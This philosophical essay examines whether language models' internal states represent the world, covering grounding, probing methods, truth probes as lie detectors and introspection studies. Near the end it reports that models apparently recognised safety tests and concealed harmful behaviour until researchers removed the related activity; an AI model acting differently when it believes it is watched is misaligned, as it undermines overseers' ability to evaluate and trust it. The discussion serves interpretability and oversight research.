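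Unlike an image classifier, a language model trained only on text has received no images of cows, only the word "cow" and the words around it. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actual token more probable. An internal state that becomes active in passages about cows might represent cows, or only the way people use the word.

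Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on text alone can't connect words with things. As Williams retells their thought experiment, a very intelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and starts answering one of the people itself. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and can't connect the signal with the thing. In this respect, it has as little contact with the islanders' world as Putnam's brain in a vat has with the world outside the vat.

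Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, gave the dispute its current name. A language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so they ask what could make a vector be about anything beyond the text. They argue that the relevant relation is referential grounding, which connects a representation with things in the world. Connecting one representation with another, such as a word with an image or with other words, isn't enough, because we would still have to explain what those representations are about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant relation but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

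Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions from existing theories of content. A state must carry information about the thing it represents, and selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that text can satisfy the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read what others say. On their view, a model trained on people's writing gets information about the world in the same indirect way. Williams doubts that text always carries enough information, because people constantly write about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional, so an occurrence of "coconut", for example, is very weak evidence that a coconut is nearby.

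The second condition is harder to satisfy, because the training program rewards a correct prediction whether or not the sentence is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to a further stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards that usually include truthfulness. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and the training program adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. If people prefer an answer because it is true, the states that helped to produce it persist partly because of how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model can have such a function without being accurate, just as an animal can when it often gives false alarms.

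Williams shows how much the kind of training could matter. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard and nobody retrains the model. It still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because most people would still write "Warsaw", but it has failed if feedback has given it the task of answering truly. The weights, internal states and output could be identical in both cases, so the training history would determine whether the model was wrong every time anyone asked.

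Feedback doesn't remove the ambiguity, however. People can reward only what they believe, so training favours true answers when people are well informed and answers that merely seem true when they aren't. If everyone who ranked the answers believed in caloric, the model would learn to explain heat by caloric. We could say that the states behind its answers had the function of tracking the truth and failed, or that they had the function of tracking what people accept and succeeded. As with cows and grass, the record of training fits both descriptions. The description in terms of truth is much more plausible for beliefs that people have checked against the world than for beliefs that nobody has checked.

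A model might also succeed by using only relations among words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could do just as well without referential grounding. Williams treats this as an empirical question. A model might answer questions about capitals using a state whose structure matches the real relation between countries and their capitals, or it might rely on which city's name most often appears with which country's. The two patterns can differ, since "Sydney" may well appear with "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does. Researchers would have to intervene on the model's internal states to find out which correspondence explains its success.

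*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes another defence, which doesn't depend on feedback. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) and Koch (2025) argue that a model's words can inherit their reference from the people who used them before. A schoolchild who repeats "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon even if she knows almost nothing about him, and the same could hold when a model produces the name. Rhee accepts this but thinks it leaves out how the inherited reference guides the model's behaviour. He answers that training turns patterns in people's use of a name into stable patterns of activity in the model. He concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference, which depends on human practice and doesn't involve understanding.

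This plausibly explains how a model's output can be about Napoleon, but it is less helpful for internal states. The word "Napoleon" belongs to a public language, so it can keep its meaning whatever goes on inside the speaker, but a pattern of activity in one network has no such public use. To say that the pattern represents Napoleon, we still need to know what it was reinforced for or what it now explains.

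Training on images doesn't automatically help either. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with their captions, probably has no referential grounding, because its training gave it no function that concerned the world. This seems too strict. By the same standard, the cow classifier, which also learned to match pictures with words that people had supplied, might represent only pictures and labels. A caption usually fits its picture because someone looked at what was in the picture, and that seems to count for at least as much as a preference between two answers.

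After the final version of their paper appeared in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote a blog post with the same title that gives more attention to robots. They had argued that merely attaching a language model to a robot wouldn't ground the model's states. In newer systems, however, engineers train one network on images, language, body positions and movements together. Some of its states persist because they help it choose actions that change the world in the intended way. This is closer to an animal's situation, since a gripper that closes on empty air has missed the cup regardless of what people have written about cups. One reader, Wojciech Kryszak, replied that a simple industrial controller also has internal states that people tuned to guide successful behaviour. A teleosemantic theorist can accept that such a controller represents temperature in a minimal sense, because Coelho Mollo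 and Millière claim only that these systems can have states with content, not that they understand anything.

They also suggest that these contents may be partly alien, because even a network that learned from human writing could track features that matter for prediction or control but match no human concept. The texture in the altered photograph may be one such feature. A state that tracked it could accurately represent a pattern people have no word for, and would seem false only to someone who assumed the state meant "cat".

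## Could researchers find out that a network systematically misrepresents?

To find out what a network's internal states track, researchers usually train a probe. They run many inputs through the network and record the activity in some part of it each time as a list of numbers. They also label each input for the property that interests them, such as whether a sentence has a singular or plural subject. The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The researchers adjust the weights and the constant, but not the network itself, until the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. They then test the probe on inputs that they held back.

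*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that informational theories of representation explain why a probe's success would matter, since success shows that the activity carries information about the property. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes this exact. Let H be the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activity, and let L be the probe's average error on new inputs, both in bits. Then

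mutual information ≥ H − L.

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the entropy H of the subject's number is one bit, so a probe that predicts the number with an average error of 0.2 bits shows that the network's activity carries at least 0.8 bits about it. But swapping the labels doesn't change mutual information, so a probe could be trained to predict the number just as accurately from a network that represented every singular subject as plural and every plural subject as singular.

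### Harding's three conditions

Harding draws three conditions from existing theories of content and suggests that a pattern of activity represents a property if it meets all of them:

- **Information:** the activity carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

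A successful probe shows that a network's activity carries information about a property. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers have to change the activity partway through a computation and see how the output changes. Suppose a model completing a sentence that begins "The man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. The researchers alter the activity so that probes can no longer detect whether the subject is singular, while probes for other properties give much the same results as before. If the model now gives "is" and "are" 50% each, it was using the information about number. If it switches to "was", the researchers have probably disturbed something else.

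Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the network's activity. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activity until probes classify the word as a noun, leaving other properties alone. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activity misrepresented the word.

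*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the last condition redundant for its own purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out because it holds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. Researchers may well be able to recognise a representation without checking that it could be false. But they would still need something like Harding's test to show that a particular state was false, and that test has a weakness when the error is systematic.

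### A map that is ten degrees out

Suppose a language model has an internal value for every city's longitude, and each value is 10 degrees too high. In the table, longitudes east of Greenwich are positive and those west of it are negative.

| City | True longitude | Internal value | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | −4 | 6 | −4 |
| Paris | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Berlin | 13 | 23 | 13 |
| Warsaw | 21 | 31 | 21 |

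A researcher trains a linear probe on the true longitudes. The best constant for such a probe is always the average label minus the weighted average of the network's internal values (Emneby, Yocum and Allen 2026, *Pretty Linear Liars*). Here the labels average 8 and the internal values average 18, so with a weight of 1 the constant is 8 − 18 = −10. The probe has learned to subtract 10, so a map drawn from its readings is perfectly accurate.

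The probe's labels came from the researcher's atlas. If the researcher had added 10 to every longitude in the atlas before training the probe, the probe's constant would have been zero and the fit would have been just as good. The probe shows that one can recover a city's longitude from the internal value, much as one can recover the temperature from a thermometer whose scale plate has slipped, but it doesn't show which scale the network is using.

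The model's answers are better evidence, though many of them wouldn't reveal the error. If someone asks whether Warsaw is east of Berlin, the model can compare 31 with 23 and answer correctly. If someone asks whether Madrid is east of Greenwich, the model will wrongly answer yes if its later layers compare Madrid's 6 with zero, but correctly answer no if they compare it with 10, the internal value for Greenwich. The error is obvious only when the model has to state a longitude and puts Warsaw at 31° east.

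But suppose the model puts Warsaw at 21° east, because the later layers also subtract 10. Then nothing it does depends on the uncorrected value, and there may be no error. On a theory that fixes content by use, an internal value of 31 would mean 21° east.

An intervention can distinguish these possibilities. The researcher changes Warsaw's internal value from 31 to 21 and asks for the longitude again. If the model answers 21, the later layers use the value as it stands, and the original value made the answers false. If the model answers 11, the later layers subtract 10, and the original value was fine.

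Harding's own test would miss the error. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers use the activity, so she uses successful probes as stand-ins for them, meaning probes whose outputs match the true labels. For Warsaw, every such probe already outputs 21, so there is nothing to correct. The test works for "waltzes" because the probe was trained on many words that the model represents correctly. For Warsaw, a probe trained on the model's answers would be a better stand-in, since it would output 31 whenever the model did, and the researcher could then compare its outputs with the atlas.

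### Reading an Othello board

The best-known experiments with probes involve the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the written moves of 20 million random legal games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. On new games, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with about 93% before training.

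Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares. More flexible, nonlinear probes misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% when the network was untrained. The researchers also altered the network's activity until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then counted the illegal moves that the model predicted for the altered board and the legal moves that it missed. Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce.

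So the network uses this activity to choose its moves, and the activity can misrepresent the board. After an alteration, the activity fits a board that the actual moves did not produce, and the network chooses moves that suit that board. But the researchers caused these errors themselves, one square at a time.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had done badly because of their labels. A linear probe for "black", "white" and "empty" labelled at most 75% of squares correctly. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" is the colour of the player about to move, labelled up to 99.6% correctly. If the network had swapped two labels in the same way on every move, a linear probe would have undone the swap without anyone noticing. In this network, though, the pattern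 that goes with black on one move goes with white on the next, so no single linear rule can recover the colours. A researcher who stopped at 75% might have concluded that the network often misrepresented the discs, when the researcher had chosen the wrong labels.

Later studies disagree about how far the network relies on the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven kinds of language model and claims more direct evidence that they learn the layout. But *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that models which made legal moves nearly 100% of the time did not use the board when researchers trained them further on small new tasks. Even in the original task, Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game the network often computes the legal moves before the whole board. So legal moves are weaker evidence that the network represents the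 board accurately than they first seem.

### Places and birth years

The longitude example simplifies a real line of research. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran names through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict either a latitude and longitude or a date from the activity at the end of each name. *More than Correlation* (2023) applies a similar method to two other models and includes world maps that show where its probes placed major cities in the United States, Britain, China and Japan. The maps would look the same if every internal longitude were 10 degrees too high.

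They might also look fairly good if the network had learned little geography. The name of a town called Villanueva suggests a Spanish-speaking country, and a probe could exploit that clue. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares a probe's score with a floor, which is how well one can predict the property from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, which is how well one can predict it from the whole input. The important quantity is

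(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg applied this approach to four influential studies on geography, Othello, truth and the demographics of a model's users. Some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

A probe's score can also fall without the network's representation becoming less accurate. In one of Garg's controlled tests, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, because the new data contained less information to recover. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The network recovered about 78% of the available information before the change and 82% after it.

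Emneby and colleagues found a different problem when they probed Llama 2 for the birth years of 8,000 people. They gave the model a name followed by "was born in 19" and looked at which decade it predicted. They then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the prediction moved towards the second person's decade.

| How they found the direction | Probe's error | Error in the predicted decade after the swap |
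|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the birth years | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Best fit, with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Search for the direction whose swaps work best | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Both columns give mean squared errors. The probe with the best fit was useless for intervention, because 13.7 is also the error without any swap. To see why, consider the weight that a probe gives to one independent direction of activity, when it has n examples and a penalty of λ on large weights:

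weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n).

Without a penalty, even an accidental covariance with birth years produces an enormous weight in any direction where the activity's variance is close to zero. The probe may then get most of its reading from activity that the network ignores. The penalty prevents this, but Emneby and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee that the probe will find the activity the network uses.

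Even a successful swap would not reveal a constant offset in the internal values, because both people's values would include it. Emneby and colleagues trained their probes on people's true birth years. They mention that Heinzerling and Inui had earlier used the years that the model itself gave, which are better suited to finding a systematic error.

### Do truth probes read beliefs?

If a probe could tell whether a model internally treated a statement as true, researchers could catch the model asserting statements it treated as false. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for this purpose on statements labelled true or false. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for the model LLaMA 30b and tested them on subjects left out of the training data. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements such as "Comets are icy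 celestial objects that orbit the sun". They correctly classified only 37% to 41% of negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding other negated statements to the training data raised this to between 53% and 60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in the training data. This is hard to avoid, because a probe learns to predict its labels, and people can confidently label only statements they already know to be true or false. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would do as well on such statements as a probe for "true".

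Collin Burns and his colleagues tried to do without labels. Their probe reads a statement and its negation, gives them probabilities p and q, and tries to minimise

(1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)².

The formula favours probabilities for a statement (p) and its negation (q) that add up to 1 and are close to 0 or 1. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple factual statements, the probes were right only 50% to 57% of the time, mostly because they had learned which sentences contained a negation. The formula also has a more basic limitation. Swapping p and q leaves it unchanged, so a probe that labelled every truth false and every falsehood true would get the same score as a perfect one.

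An example in the same paper closely resembles the longitude case. A forecaster earns money by predicting share prices and relies entirely on an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster reverses whatever the uncle says and is always right. The correct forecasts depend on the uncle's opinions but aren't his opinions, because he uses his own forecasts when he buys shares. Levinstein and Herrmann explain this with Harding's conditions, since the correct forecasts carry information but the uncle doesn't use them. Similarly, a probe may extract the truth from a model that represents the opposite.

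More recent experiments support the distinction between what a probe can detect in a model and what the model uses. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished true from false premises in the model Minerva-7B with 77% accuracy, but interventions based on the probe did not engage the mechanism behind the model's false answers. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a truth probe down into simpler features and found that the features most closely aligned with it need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. These results count against treating a truth probe's output as the model's belief, but they leave open whether models have beliefs, which Levinstein and Herrmann regard as largely an empirical question.

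### When a model describes itself

Researchers could also ask the model about its own states, but its answer may only be the kind that training favoured, rather than the result of examining those states.

Some experiments check for this by adding a pattern of activity that researchers associate with a particular word, then asking the model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers tell the model that they will inject a thought on half the trials. A model that always said yes would be right half the time, but it couldn't reliably name the word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from such experiments that models have at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the models tested. The paper also warns that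 the setting is unlike anything the models meet in training or ordinary use.

Such results are good evidence that some reports depend on the state they are about. They are weaker evidence that the reports are correct, because a report can vary reliably with a state and still misdescribe it. Suppose a model says "I'm curious" when, and only when, a certain state is active, so that researchers can produce the report by injecting the state and stop it by removing the state. If the state's only other effects are to shorten the model's answers and make it change the subject, then it is more like boredom than curiosity, and the report is wrong every time.

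In the weather system with swapped labels, "cold" might mean hot. It is less convincing to defend this model by saying that "curious" means bored in its reports, because "curious" is an English word with a public meaning. Researchers could discover the error by comparing the model's reports about the state with what the state does in the rest of the network.

A study that Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic published in July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, makes some comparisons of this kind. It introduces a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds the words that a pattern of activity disposes a model to say, now or later in the text. Let h be the activity in one layer and h′ the activity in the final layer at the same or a later point in the text. The researchers calculate

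J = the average of ∂h′/∂h,

which is how much a small change in h changes h′ on average, over a thousand varied prompts. They use J to convert the activity into a score for every word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary.

The labels in this method come from the model's vocabulary, not from an experimenter. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five, while the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

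The lens alone can't reveal a systematic misdescription. In the imaginary model, it would show "curious" for the boredom-like state, because the state disposes the model to say that word. But Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the activity that the lens picks out, and found that the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding activity could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. This suggests that the activity did more than prompt a word, and that it worked somewhat as one would expect if the model had recognised that it was being tested.

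Another experiment links what models say with what they do. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and removing the activity that the training had added largely undid the improvement.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens gives an approximate and incomplete picture. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss states for which the model has no single-token word, including states with the alien contents that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe.

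The study compares this activity with what people can consciously access. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes consciously accessible brain activity as activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. A state can have all these uses whether or not it feels like anything to be in it, and the study takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. *J-Space*, an independent discussion of the work, likewise says that the work does not show whether Claude has experiences. If a model said "I see red" whenever a particular state was active, these methods could help researchers find out what the state responded to and what the model used it for, but not whether the model was experiencing red.
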